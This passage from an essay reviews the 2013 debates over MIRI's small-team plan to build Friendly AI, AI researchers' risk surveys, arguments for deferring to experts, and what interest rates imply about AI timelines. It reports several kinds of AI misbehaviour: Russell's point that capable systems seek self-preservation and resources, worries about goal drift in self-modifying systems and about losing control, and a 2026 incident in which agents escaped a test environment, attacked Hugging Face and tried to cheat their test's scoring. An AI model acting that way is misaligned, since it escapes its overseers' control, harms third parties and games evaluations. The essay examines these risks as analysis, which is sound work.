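A donor estimating MIRI's chances had to consider when advanced AI would arrive, whether MIRI's approach would be relevant to it, how much other researchers would do, and how well governments and companies would respond. These questions are largely separate, but Shulman noticed that Yudkowsky's answers to all of them leaned towards making his own work more important. Other people's answers were more mixed. We would expect this pattern if a bias had affected all of Yudkowsky's answers, though it doesn't show that any particular answer was wrong.

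Yudkowsky asked Shulman several times for the smallest achievement that would change his mind. Shulman suggested two developments in AI that people like Peter Norvig, a research director at Google, would judge to be as big as Judea Pearl's causal networks, a widely used method for reasoning about cause and effect. He thought this would strongly support the idea that a small MIRI team could be more productive than the rest of the field, but would not establish that the team would succeed. In his view, even people as productive as Einstein or von Neumann would not have had a high probability of building a Friendly AI before the rest of the world built something else.

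Yudkowsky replied that MIRI should not publish two such breakthroughs, since much less would be enough to raise the money it needed. Shulman then proposed that independent AI researchers compare the output of MIRI's workshops with other work, where possible without knowing who had produced it. Yudkowsky called academics' judgement a terrible test for anything without overwhelming evidence behind it, and didn't expect MIRI to pass such a test before the end of the world. Shulman also offered to choose a test from a list of what MIRI planned to attempt over one, three and five years, but they did not agree on one.

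Yudkowsky's view of academics' incentives gave him some reason to reject academics as judges. But a group that rejects them needs another way to find out if it is wrong, as another bad winter could have shown that the light bulbs didn't work. Yudkowsky proposed no observation that would make MIRI give up its AI plan before the outcome was known.

Shulman thought that MIRI had reduced the risk, though by less than ten percentage points, and that a 10% chance of preventing a catastrophe was far more than a charity needed to offer to be worthwhile. Governments had spent more than $100 million on tracking asteroids, though the chance of one like the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs hitting the Earth was about 1 in 100 million a year. By that standard, a 10% reduction in the risk of human extinction would be worth trillions of dollars.

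Probabilities mattered to him because donors had other choices. His examples in Hurford's thread were investing the money until better opportunities appeared, building up the effective altruism movement, improving forecasting, and paying for more work like that of Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher who was then finishing his book *Superintelligence*. He asked whether it would have been better, in 1960, to have ten clever people work on Friendly AI until 1980 or to have a billion dollars and a large supporting movement starting in 1990. Yudkowsky said he would rather have both, and that MIRI had diverted resources to CFAR until it was running. Even Muehlhauser, who ran MIRI, guessed that building the movement and learning more were still the best ways to reduce the risk from AI.

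### Other ways for things to go well

Yudkowsky did not see how the planet could survive without MIRI or an equivalent, but Shulman gave several reasons to think it could.

AI systems might first become about as capable as people. Their designers could restrain them as societies restrain people, and could also test copies of them, inspect their internal states and alter their desires. Such systems could then do the safety research. Shulman started from MIRI's assumption that 10 to 50 people could solve the problem in less than 50 years. He wrote that 100 to 500 AIs running 1,200 times as fast should then need less than a month. At that speed, each AI does a century of work in a month, so a hundred of them do 10,000 years of work, compared with 2,500 for 50 people working for 50 years. The argument also covers work that must be done in sequence, because a single AI would have the equivalent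 of a hundred years to do it.

Wei Dai thought this was risky. People would have to check the work, and in a month they could check very little of a century's worth. He also expected such systems to be better at technical problems than at philosophical ones, so they might speed up AI more than they helped make it safe. Shulman agreed that the method carried risks and depended partly on peace and cooperation between countries. He argued only that it lowered the chance of disaster without MIRI, and it could do that without being safe or certain.

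He also expected other people to start working on the problem. He said Norvig and Bill Gates already knew about the risk but thought it was too early to act, and would work on it if they saw general AI coming or were building it themselves. If a small group could solve the problem in a few decades, a large part of the AI field could probably solve it in a fraction of the time. So the more confident someone is that a dozen people can solve it, the more they should expect from the thousands who might join later.

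Yudkowsky's best answer was that people who came to safety late might not work on it carefully. An engineer who adds safety at the end of a project because a manager asked for it may miss the fatal traps. But this answer makes the case for a small team depend on the quality of everyone else's future work, and the lack of interest in 2013 was only weak evidence of how good that work would be.

### Confident wrong answers

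Wei Dai worried about what would happen if the team believed it had succeeded. The designers of a Friendly AI would have to answer many philosophical questions, explicitly or not, such as what people's values really are and how a rational agent should make decisions. Some of their answers might govern the future permanently. Yet philosophers have fully solved almost none of the significant problems in their field. Wei Dai therefore took the outside view, predicting the team's results from the record of similar efforts, and concluded that it was very unlikely to have complete and correct solutions to a whole range of such problems.

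He told Yudkowsky he was afraid that Yudkowsky would solve the problems incorrectly while thinking he had solved them correctly, not that he would fail and waste the donors' money. A team can stop if it knows it has failed, but it will go ahead if it believes a false proof of safety. In 2011 he had compared this with cryptography, where experts have proved systems secure and later found that the proof contained an error or used the wrong definition of security. Such mistakes still happened after decades of practice, and he expected proofs about AI to be harder. He was not convinced that even a world-class team would do more good than harm by trying.

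This goes to the heart of the plan, because the promise to stop protects nobody from an error that the team cannot see.

Yudkowsky replied that hard philosophical problems are confusing rather than complicated, and that their true answers would probably fit on a page once the confusion was resolved. He did not count himself among the philosophers who had failed, because they seemed to think in a completely different way. Wei Dai pointed out that a short answer can be very hard to find. Whether P equals NP, a famous open problem in computer science, has a yes-or-no answer. Dai was also unsatisfied with Yudkowsky's solution to the problem of what makes moral claims true.

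One commenter suggested that philosophy's record looks worse than it is, because once people solve a philosophical problem, it often becomes a science and they stop counting it as philosophy. Wei Dai answered that people could check the solutions to most of those problems by experiment or proof, and that the problems facing the team did not seem to be checkable in either way.

Christiano made a different objection, that safe AI might not require anyone to solve these problems. Designers could aim for a machine that pursues what people would want if they had thought for longer, or one that leaves its owners in control and able to make further choices. People can keep control of a machine without formally defining control. He argued that there are usually many ways to achieve something, and that they are unlikely to all depend on the same impossible step unless there is a strong reason. He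 wanted to know why Wei Dai and Yudkowsky were both so confident that the problem was that hard.

Wei Dai answered that while careful people were developing ways to stay in control, others would deploy each new kind of AI at once, and the careful people could lose most of their influence through even a short delay. He thought that only a single dominant authority could prevent this. Christiano agreed that such an authority could help, as it could with any dangerous technology, but saw no proof that it was necessary. He would tentatively call a project an improvement if it sped up serious safety work twice as much as it sped up AI, and a clear improvement if the ratio was ten to one.

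Neither Wei Dai nor Christiano could prove his case in 2013. Wei Dai argued convincingly that false confidence was dangerous, but less convincingly that every approach involved unsolved philosophical problems. But Christiano's reply does little to support the small-team plan. If people can make AI safe in steps, by ordinary methods, then ordinary researchers can do much of the work and have less need of a special group.

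### The conversation of October 2013

Karnofsky said he called the October meeting because he kept hearing complaints about MIRI's strategy from two of the other participants, Dario Amodei and the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt. Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser spoke for MIRI. Karnofsky wanted to know whether MIRI was trying to build its own AI or to produce results that anybody could use, and whether it was attracting the right people.

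Much of the early discussion in Open Philanthropy's transcript is about whether an AI has to be designed for safety from the beginning. Muehlhauser compared such an AI to an autopilot, whose engineers choose a different structure than they would if it only had to work. He also said the easiest and fastest route to general AI was probably a massive patchwork of machine learning and narrower programs, very different from what a designer concerned with safety would build. If he was right, MIRI's team had chosen a slower route than its competitors could take.

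Steinhardt thought that the more technical work people did on safety, the later in a project they could add it. Building it in from the start would take less technical work, but they would have to persuade far more developers. He also doubted that mathematicians, whom MIRI was trying to attract, had the best skills for the problem.

Amodei asked whether a Friendly AI could include a vision system that Google might build in 10 or 20 years, as good as human vision but based on statistical methods whose internal workings nobody fully understood. Yudkowsky was basically happy with this if the learning algorithm was well understood and the system only formed beliefs about the world. He was nervous about systems that learned what to do, and most of all about those that could modify themselves, because one bad change could permanently alter their goals.

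They also disagreed about testing. Yudkowsky accepted that 1,000 successful trials are good evidence about the next one if the conditions are the same, but he argued that an AI that becomes far more capable than people is no longer in the conditions it was tested in. He doubted that statistical testing could give even 90% confidence in such a system. Steinhardt agreed that making it safe would take much more work than sending a rover to Mars, but did not think this work should rely entirely on formal proof. He pointed to the human brain, which makes almost no decision in a single place and keeps working when it loses a part. Yudkowsky replied that brains break all the time and can't edit their own code.

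### The plan against the six conditions in 2013

Shulman cited a survey of the 100 most cited authors in AI as evidence that the problem plausibly mattered. The median answers supported the claim that AI could threaten humanity within a century, but only about a third had replied, and he wanted to check for bias.

Researchers did neglect AI safety, but the reason was uncertain. Yudkowsky thought they lacked the necessary care, which might never change, while Shulman thought they considered it too early and would start work when AI came closer. The difference matters a great deal because the plan assumed nobody else would do the job in time.

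Even Furcas granted that a few people could make progress on some of the mathematics. But there was no good evidence that they could solve the whole problem, let alone build a general AI, before everyone else. Shulman's comparison with the Manhattan Project suggests that the team would have needed many of the world's best scientists.

MIRI was weakest at telling progress from error. Shulman liked the workshops because visiting researchers could judge whether the work was good. But Yudkowsky rejected academic judges, MIRI meant to keep its most important results secret, and no experiment could yet show whether a theory of far more capable systems was right. This weakness undermined the best argument for a small team, the promise to abandon an unsafe design, because the team would first have to recognise that the design was unsafe.

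MIRI could get money more easily than talent. Its donors paid for workshops and a small staff, and Tallinn had studied its arguments closely. But Yudkowsky thought that Norvig would be hard to lure away from Google even to review MIRI's claims, and Muehlhauser did not know how to get 400 hours from Andrew Ng, a leader in machine learning.

The plan avoided the problem of getting others to use the research, because a team that builds the AI itself doesn't have to persuade anybody to adopt its results. But this only works if the team builds the AI first. If it falls behind, it has to take its theory to developers who have already chosen a different design, and Yudkowsky had little hope of making such a system safe. Wei Dai saw a further danger in partial success. He thought some of MIRI's research, such as its work on how an ideal agent makes decisions, would also help people build general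 AI sooner, leaving less time for any other solution.

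## AI experts' view of the risk, and when to defer to experts

Most of MIRI's critics in 2013 disputed its arguments. A donor could instead have deferred to AI researchers, who knew the technology best, and donated elsewhere if those researchers considered the danger small. Researchers have since surveyed the field several times, so we can check how well that policy would have worked.

### What researchers said before 2015

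In 2009 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the field's main scientific society, published the conclusions of a panel of leading researchers. The panel was generally sceptical that AI would suddenly become far more capable by improving itself, or that people would lose control of intelligent systems on a large scale. But it wanted more research on predicting the behaviour of complex systems. In November 2014 the roboticist Rodney Brooks wrote that it was a mistake to worry about malevolent AI in the next few hundred years.

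Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook, took the opposite view that year. He worried about AI that makes very good decisions in pursuit of the wrong goal. People find it hard to write down everything they value, and a system that optimises only part of it will often push the rest to an extreme. Any sufficiently capable system would also act to keep itself running and gain resources, because both help with its task. MIRI had been making much the same argument for years.

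So a donor who wanted to follow prominent researchers in 2014 had to choose which ones. Public statements also come mostly from people with strong views. Katja Grace writes in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that people often assumed nobody working in AI was worried. The survey Shulman cited in 2013 had too few replies to settle the matter.

### Four surveys

Grace leads AI Impacts, a research project that has asked authors from top AI venues nearly identical questions since 2016. Among other things, respondents estimate when "high-level machine intelligence" will exist, meaning that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They also estimate the risk of disaster, though the wording of that question has varied. In 2016 respondents divided 100% probability among five long-run outcomes of such machines, the worst being "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". From 2022 some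 respondents also estimated the chance of AI advances causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

| Survey taken | Respondents | Worst outcome in the question | Median chance | Even odds of machines better at every task by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | Extremely bad | 5% | 2061 |
| 2022 | 738 | Both wordings | 5% for each | 2059 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | Both wordings | 5% for each | 2047 |
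| December 2024 | 1,580 | Extinction or disempowerment | 10% | 2042 |

The 2016 median comes from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reported the latest results in September 2026, more than 18 months after the researchers gave their answers.

The median doubled between 2023 and 2024, but opinion probably moved much less. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a median can stay at 5% for years and then jump to 10% when a few respondents raise their answers. In AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), 48% of respondents already gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues' *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* puts that share at 38% to 51% for 2023, depending on the question, and Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) puts it at 51%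 for 2024. The mean answer to the question about extinction or disempowerment rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%.

Researchers changed their minds more about when advanced AI would arrive. In 2016 they expected machines to do every task better than humans in 45 years, but by the end of 2024 they expected it in 18. The share who wanted society to give safety research more priority also rose, from 49% in 2016 to 69% in 2022 and 72% in 2024. A separate survey of machine-learning researchers, *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), found 68%.

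The typical researcher gave extinction or something as bad a 5% chance the first time AI Impacts asked, a year or two after Brooks's remark, so it is misleading to say that the experts used to dismiss the danger and later changed their minds. A donor who relied on the survey rather than on the most quotable people would have considered the danger serious in 2016.

### How much the answers are worth

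Many people suspect that worried researchers are more likely to reply. About 15% of those invited took part in 2023 and 10% in 2024. AI Impacts tries to limit the bias by paying respondents and not mentioning risk in the invitation. In 2023, 95% of those who answered anything reached the end, so few people left when they saw questions about extinction. The best evidence against the bias is that respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median, 5%, as everyone else.

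That answers the charge of bias but raises another problem. If experts who have barely considered a question give the same answer as the rest, the answer may not depend much on their expertise. They could be saying what an intelligent person would say about anything that seems unlikely but not absurd.

The wording of the question also affects the estimates. In 2022 the median was 5% for extinction caused by AI in general and 10% for extinction caused by people's failure to control AI, although the second is only one way for the first to happen. Different people answered the two questions, so no respondent was inconsistent, but the gap suggests that the estimates are rough. In the latest survey, researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would do every *task* better than people by 2042, and a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every *occupation* by 2098. Grace and her co-authors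 could not explain a similar gap in earlier surveys. They describe their respondents as experts in AI research, not in forecasting.

The surveys show that AI researchers are not confident the technology is safe, but cannot establish whether the chance of disaster is 2% or 20%.

### The statement of 2023 and the disagreements of 2026

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Russell signed it, as did Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern neural networks. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* also lists Sam Altman of OpenAI, Daniela Amodei of Anthropic and Lila Ibrahim of Google DeepMind as signatories.

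People with very different views could sign the one-sentence statement because it gave no probability, date or remedy. The list of signatures also doesn't show how many people declined to sign. But the statement made it much harder to claim that only outsiders took the risk of extinction seriously.

Experts still disagreed widely in 2026 about the size and nature of the risk. In September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that it and OpenAI were racing to build systems they could not fully control. His colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade above 10% (Los Angeles Times, *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?*, 2026). Christiano, who in 2013 had doubted that safe AI required solving deep philosophical problems, now saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon (Chivers, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic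 researcher’s human extinction warning*, 2026). Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at about half in a set of interviews (SMARTmania, *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*). The interviewers found their subjects through their own contacts, and safety staff were overrepresented.

Other researchers object to such forecasts altogether. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, says that scientific claims have to be falsifiable. Eric Xing, who has doctorates in microbiology and computer science, argues that making a deadly virus takes many delicate physical steps, any of which can ruin the result. His argument is a reason to think one kind of catastrophe is less likely, but it doesn't rule out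 others. Khlaaf's objection is harder to answer because we can't test a forecast of extinction by waiting to see if it happens. Forecasters can partly meet her demand by committing to smaller predictions that can be checked along the way.

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. Academics were more sceptical than company researchers that it would lead to explosive growth.

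Expert studies sometimes report high probabilities for outcomes less severe than extinction. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 risks each had a more than 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years, but a loss of over $100 billion was enough to count as catastrophic. Researchers who accept the risk also disagree about what to do. In the latest AI Impacts survey, 34% preferred faster progress over the next five years, 34% slower, and 29% the current pace.

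### The case for deferring

Gregory Lewis argues in *In defence of epistemic modesty* (2017) that in nearly all cases you should give your own conviction no more weight than that of an epistemic peer, meaning someone equally well placed to judge. He also argues that you should give more weight to the views of people who know more than you do.

His first argument is from symmetry. Adam is 80% sure that a tree is an oak, and Beatrice, who is just as good at identifying trees and has heard the same arguments, is only 40% sure. An onlooker who knew nothing else would say 60%. Adam should say the same, because he has no better reason than the onlooker to favour his own opinion. Going over the shape of the leaves again doesn't help, because he already took it into account when he arrived at 80% and would be counting it twice.

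The second argument is that averages are more accurate than individuals. If people's errors are independent and equally large on average, the typical error of the group's mean shrinks with the square root of its size. The mean of ten people has about a third of one person's typical error, and the mean of 100 has a tenth. Lewis acknowledges that opinions are often not independent, and for AI this matters a great deal. If every pair of people has errors with a correlation of *r*, the typical error of the mean of *n* people is √(*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*) times one person's. With a correlation of 0.25, a number chosen only for illustration, the mean's typical error never falls below half of one person's, however many people you ask. A survey of 2,778 researchers who read the same papers might then be no more accurate than the average of four independent ones. Market prices also combine many opinions,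 and traders, unlike survey respondents, lose money when they are wrong.

Lewis's third argument is that confident outsiders are usually wrong. People remember the mavericks who turned out to be right, but many more were wrong and have been forgotten. His impression, which is not based on a count, is that even people known for being right against the consensus resemble venture capitalists, who do better than chance but still fail more often than not.

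He also asks critics who explain why the experts are biased how they themselves are any better. Evidence that academics chase publications is a reason to trust them less, but not to trust MIRI more. MIRI's staff had incentives too, since their donors believed in the danger. And academics with poor incentives may still know more than the critic.

The philosopher Nick Beckstead had proposed a milder rule in a 2013 essay, *Common Sense as a Prior*. He suggested starting from what a broad coalition of trustworthy people would believe if they had your evidence, and choosing those people by signs of good judgement that many others would accept. You may depart from their current beliefs only if you expect your evidence to persuade them. Outsiders can apply this rule by presenting the argument to able people who have no stake in it and seeing how many change their minds. When Karnofsky complained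 in 2012 that MIRI had few impressive endorsements, he was close to saying that it had not passed this test.

### Yudkowsky's reply

In his book, Yudkowsky argues against adopting modesty as a general rule. He accepts that you should often trust experts, for instance on the short-term price of a share, but thinks you have to look at how each system works to know when to trust them.

Yudkowsky also argues that modesty does not let you avoid relying on your own judgement, because somebody has to decide who counts as an expert, and cranks can choose experts who agree with them. He denies that a careful thinker should be held back because a deluded one would feel just as sure. A dreamer may be unable to tell that he is dreaming, but it doesn't follow that people who are awake can't tell either. That point is sound, but people who disagree about AI all feel sure they are thinking clearly, so they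 need evidence besides the feeling. Yudkowsky's advice to make bets and run experiments would provide it, and the bet he lost against the Higgs boson shows that feeling sure is not enough.

Another objection is that strong modesty requires strange beliefs. When Shulman pressed him for numbers, Lewis put the probability that God exists at about 10%, because well-informed people tend to be atheists but some very capable people are not, and the probability that Jesus was resurrected at 0.5%. Some atheists would find those figures far too high. Lewis also concedes that most philosophers who study disagreement reject views like his, so a modest person should apparently reject modesty too. He exempts modesty from its own rule, which he admits is inelegant.

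His most useful idea is to keep two numbers, one based on your own impression of the evidence and one that also takes other people's opinions into account. The first is the one to report when people are pooling their views. If Adam says 80% and Beatrice has already moved to 60% because of him, averaging their numbers counts Adam's view one and a half times. The second is the one to use when deciding what to do.

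Sumner, the economist Yudkowsky relied on in his Japan example, develops his own theories and tries to persuade other economists of them. But he says that anyone who became dictator should carry out the consensus policy rather than their own.

For MIRI, the distinction is between doing research and building an AI. A researcher can spend years on an idea that is probably wrong, because the whole field benefits if it turns out to be right and little is lost if it doesn't. If everybody always deferred, nobody would find the experts' mistakes. But a team that builds and launches a powerful AI is in the position of Sumner's dictator. Everyone bears the consequences if the design is wrong, so the team should act on what it believes after giving full weight to the people who disagree.

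### Who the experts are

Lewis admits that modesty is hard to apply when it's unclear which experts to ask. In the early 1940s, most experts on explosives would probably have said that nobody was about to make a bomb thousands of times more powerful than existing ones. The physicists on the Manhattan Project, who were the right people to ask, would have said the opposite.

In September 2016 Karnofsky, by then running the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, published *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*. He now thought the risks from advanced AI were much more important than he had when he criticised the Singularity Institute. He had also concluded that no established field could claim the relevant expertise, since the question mixed technical and social matters and did not belong to any branch of computer science. He was surprised that something so important had received so little attention,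 much of it from effective altruists. These changes of mind did not commit him to MIRI's approach.

If Karnofsky was right, there was no expert consensus in 2013 for a modest donor to defer to, only the opinions of experts on related subjects. Machine learning researchers are experts on some parts of the question, such as what current methods can do, why they fail and what might improve them soon. Their expertise is less useful for predicting when machines will outdo people at everything, whether governments would react in time, or how a system much more capable than its designers would behave. By Grace and colleagues' calculation, the date when researchers expected machines to outdo people at everything moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023, which also makes it hard to treat their earlier forecasts as expert knowledge.

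People who study AI risk full time know the arguments better, but they are not a neutral sample. Lewis gives a parallel from philosophy, where most specialists in religion believe in God and most other philosophers don't, probably in part because believers are more likely to choose the subject. The effect can be large. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a Harvard event about AI risk gave a median estimate of about 50% for extinction or disempowerment before anybody spoke, compared with the 5% that AI researchers gave in 2023. Selection also works in the other direction. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys may contain too many researchers who are optimistic about their field, and people who thought AI was likely to kill everyone would presumably be less keen to build it.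 Company employees also have salaries at stake, and Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind told the interviewers that they should be suspicious of her for that reason.

A sensible donor would therefore consult different people on different parts of the question, for example machine-learning researchers on the technology, people with good forecasting records on dates, and both critics and supporters on the argument that AI is dangerous. This is less modest than Lewis would like, because the donor has to decide how to combine their answers.

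### What a story about bad incentives is worth

The civilizational inadequacy argument gives a reason to discount the experts, which is that their incentives kept them away from the problem. A calculation with invented numbers shows that this kind of explanation proves little.

Suppose that 2% of outsiders' claims that a field has missed something important are right. Suppose also that you could tell a plausible story about bad incentives for 90% of the right claims and 60% of the wrong ones, since nearly every field has some bad incentives. Out of 1,000 claims, 20 are right, and 18 of those have such a story. Of the 980 wrong claims, 588 also have one. So a claim with such a story has about a 3% chance (18/606) of being right.

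Now suppose you find evidence that the experts never examined the argument. You would find this for 60% of the right claims but only 6% of the wrong ones, because most bad arguments fail as soon as a competent person looks at them. That leaves 12 right claims and about 59 wrong ones, so the chance that the claim is right is about 17%.

| What you know about the claim | Found when it is right | Found when it is wrong | Chance that it is right |
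|---|---|---|---|
| Only that an outsider makes it | – | – | 2% |
| There is a story about bad incentives | 90% | 60% | 3% |
| The experts never examined the argument | 60% | 6% | 17% |
| Both, if they are independent | 54% | 3.6% | 23% |

Bad incentives are one reason experts would fail to examine an argument, so the two pieces of evidence are probably not independent, and 23% is too high. The ratio between the two percentages matters more than their size. A story accompanies nearly every correct claim, but it is weak evidence because it also accompanies most of the wrong ones.

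Even with a 17% chance of being right, the outsider is probably wrong. The next step, which Lewis and Beckstead recommend, is to show the experts the argument. If half of the right claims and a tenth of the wrong ones then persuade the experts, a claim that persuades them has about an even chance of being right, up from 17%. For a danger as large as extinction, a much lower chance would justify more research.

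This description only partly fits AI. Few researchers had studied the argument closely, and even in 2023 only about 10% of respondents said that the social effects of smarter-than-human machines had been a particular interest of theirs. But "never examined" is too strong, because the 2009 panel had discussed loss of control and Norvig, by Shulman's account, knew about the risk. In the terms of the example, the evidence in 2013 was stronger than a story about incentives but weaker than a finding that nobody had examined the argument.

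In 2022, AI Impacts showed survey respondents a summary of Russell's argument. Only 18% said that it did not point at a real or important problem, and 58% called the problem very important or among the most important in the field. But fewer thought it was urgent, with 40% saying it was less valuable to work on at the time than other problems in AI and only 27% saying it was more valuable. The summary included no counterargument, which probably made respondents more receptive to it.

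### What the early outsiders got right and wrong

Yudkowsky and his colleagues were right that the problem deserved serious attention, and they said so many years before the heads of the largest AI companies did. They also deserve some credit for how they thought AI would go wrong. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and attacked the company Hugging Face. SMARTmania reports that about 700 agents took part, mainly to find out how the test was scored and how to cheat it. The incident resembles what MIRI and Russell had described, in which a system takes harmful steps because they help with its task. The incident does not show that such systems would try to kill anyone.

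They have not been proved right about the size of the danger. Nate Soares, MIRI's president, told Scripps News that everyone dying is the most likely outcome, while the median researcher in the latest survey gave a 10% chance to a broader set of disasters. Either estimate makes the problem important, but the two lead to different policies, because a person who expects to die has much less to lose by stopping AI altogether.

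The early outsiders predicted dates badly. Yudkowsky, for example, forecast nanotechnology wars by 2015. His forecast was too early, whereas the researchers have moved their own expected date 19 years closer between the 2016 and 2024 surveys. Neither group's record gives much reason to trust its forecasts about timing.

The institute was also mostly wrong about the kind of AI that would be built. The leading systems of 2026 are huge neural networks rather than the product of a few deep ideas and a dozen people. Companies train them on enormous amounts of data with computing power that no small nonprofit can afford. Muehlhauser's guess about machine learning was closer, but MIRI did not plan to take that route. Mainstream researchers were better guides here, since many were already working on the methods that succeeded.

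A donor in 2013 would therefore have done best to listen to the outsiders about whether the problem mattered and to the field about how AI would be built. The surveys support the first of the six conditions, that the problem matters. They complicate the second, systematic neglect, because many researchers in 2022 accepted that the problem was important but still preferred to work on something else for the time being. That fits Shulman's view that researchers were waiting at least as well as Yudkowsky's view that they did not care enough. On whether a few people could make progress, 57% of respondents in 2022 thought Russell's problem was harder than other problems in AI, but agreement that a problem is hard and important does not give any particular group an advantage in solving it.

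## Interest rates and what financial markets say about AI

In January 2023, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish used bond markets to gauge how soon investors expected transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. They looked at markets because investors, unlike researchers who answer surveys, lose money on bad forecasts. Their forum post, *AGI and the EMH*, is named after the efficient-market hypothesis, which holds that prices already reflect public information. They argued that investors did not expect such AI in the next 30 years, whether safe or fatal.

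This is a serious objection to people who believe they saw AI's importance before everyone else. Yudkowsky himself accepts that outsiders can rarely beat heavily traded prices, and US government bonds are among the most heavily traded assets. Noticing that these bonds are badly mispriced could make someone a fortune, unlike noticing a neglected research topic.

### Why AI should raise interest rates

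The argument concerns real interest rates, which are what lenders earn after inflation. People have little reason to save now if they expect to be much richer next year, or if they expect to die before then. If enough people save less, borrowers have to offer more interest to attract savings. Real rates should therefore rise whether people expect AI to make them much richer or to kill them.

To see by how much, suppose a saver gives up $1 of spending today and gets back $1 plus interest at the real rate *r* a year later. The later money is worth less to her for three reasons. She is impatient, and discounts the future by ρ a year. There is a yearly chance δ of human extinction, in which case she never spends the money. And if her spending grows at the rate *g*, an extra dollar means less to her, by about γ% for each 1% of growth. When the numbers are small these reductions roughly add up,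 so she will save only if the interest makes up for all of them:

*r* = ρ + δ + γ*g*

Chow and colleagues include the chance of extinction in ρ, but the calculation is easier to follow with that chance as a separate term. With ρ at 1%, γ at 1 and no risk of extinction, growth of 2% gives a real interest rate of 3%, and growth of 10% gives 11%. If growth stays at 2% but there is a 5% chance of extinction each year, the rate is 8%. For safe transformative AI, they assume growth of 30% a year, which would give a rate of 31%.

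They explain the extinction term with an extreme case. Imagine you think there is a 50% chance that everyone will be dead next year, and that otherwise your income will stay the same. If you borrow $10 without interest, you expect to repay $5 on average. You would want to borrow at any rate below 100%.

### Rates at the end of 2022

Actual rates were far below these levels. The 30-year real rate in the United States ended 2022 at 1.6% and had been below zero as late as March. In autumn 2021 the British government sold a 50-year inflation-linked bond at a real rate of −2.4%.

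Investors are unsure when transformative AI will arrive, so Chow and colleagues also built a model in which it has some chance of arriving every year. They assumed a 15% chance that it would then kill everyone and an 85% chance that growth would jump to 30%. The model shows how far different beliefs should raise the 30-year real rate:

| Belief about transformative AI | Predicted rise in the 30-year real rate |
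|---|---|
| 10% chance by 2043 | 0.5 points |
| 20% chance by 2043 | 1.1 points |
| 45% chance by 2043 | about 3 points |
| 50% chance by 2032 | 6.5 points |
| 50% chance by 2027 | 13 points |

The 45% row follows a well-known forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. The predicted rate depends surprisingly little on whether AI is safe or fatal. With her dates, it is 5.8% if AI is certain to be safe and 6.3% if it is certain to be fatal.

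The lower rows are strong evidence about what investors believed, because real rates in the data had never gone above 5% and a rise of 6.5 or 13 points would have been impossible to miss. The upper rows are much weaker evidence. With no prospect of transformative AI, the model predicts a rate of 2.8%, which is 1.2 points above the actual one. That error is larger than the effect of a 20% chance of transformative AI by 2043. Investors in 2022 clearly did not expect transformative AI within ten years, but they could have given it a modest chance within 20 years without anyone being able to tell from the bond market.

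### Do rates really follow growth?

The formula comes from a standard economic model. The academic version of the argument, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023), checks it against history by comparing real interest rates with later growth in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, using inflation-linked bonds. Countries tended to grow faster in the 10 to 20 years after their rates had been high. The paper also uses surveys of professional forecasters covering 89 countries. When forecasters raised their ten-year growth forecast by one percentage point, real rates rose by about half a point on average, with estimates ranging from 0.2 to 1 point.

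Read literally, this puts γ nearer 0.5 than 1, so a jump in growth from 2% to 10% would add about 4 points to the real rate rather than 8. That would still be easy to see. But changes in expected growth explained no more than a tenth of the changes in rates, so a small rise or fall in rates is weak evidence of a change in expected growth. The November 2023 draft has only a placeholder for a planned test that would use news about patents to show that growth expectations cause rates to move. The historical data also include no growth close to 30%.

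The evidence on extinction is thinner, because nobody can measure how the risk has changed over time. It comes mostly from studies of individuals. In Malawi, people saved more and invested more in education after a new AIDS treatment lengthened their lives. People who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. These studies support the idea that people who expect to die early invest less in their future, but they don't show that bond prices would reflect a threat to everybody. The argument's two versions also conflict on the Cold War. The forum post reports that people who feared nuclear war saved less, but the draft mostly reports that they saved more.

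### Where the formula could fail

Chow and colleagues list several exceptions. Uncertainty about growth leads people to save as a precaution, which lowers the real rate by half of γ² times the variance of growth. With γ at 1 and a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the rate falls by 2 percentage points. Rates might also stay low if AI kept inventing things people badly wanted to buy, so that an extra dollar remained as valuable as before, or if people cared mainly about being richer than their neighbours. A commenter under *AGI cannot be predicted from real interest rates* conceded the point about extra dollars as a weakness, but replied that most investors would probably still expect additional spending to matter less to them once they were rich. On that view, low rates are still evidence, but they don't directly measure anyone's beliefs.

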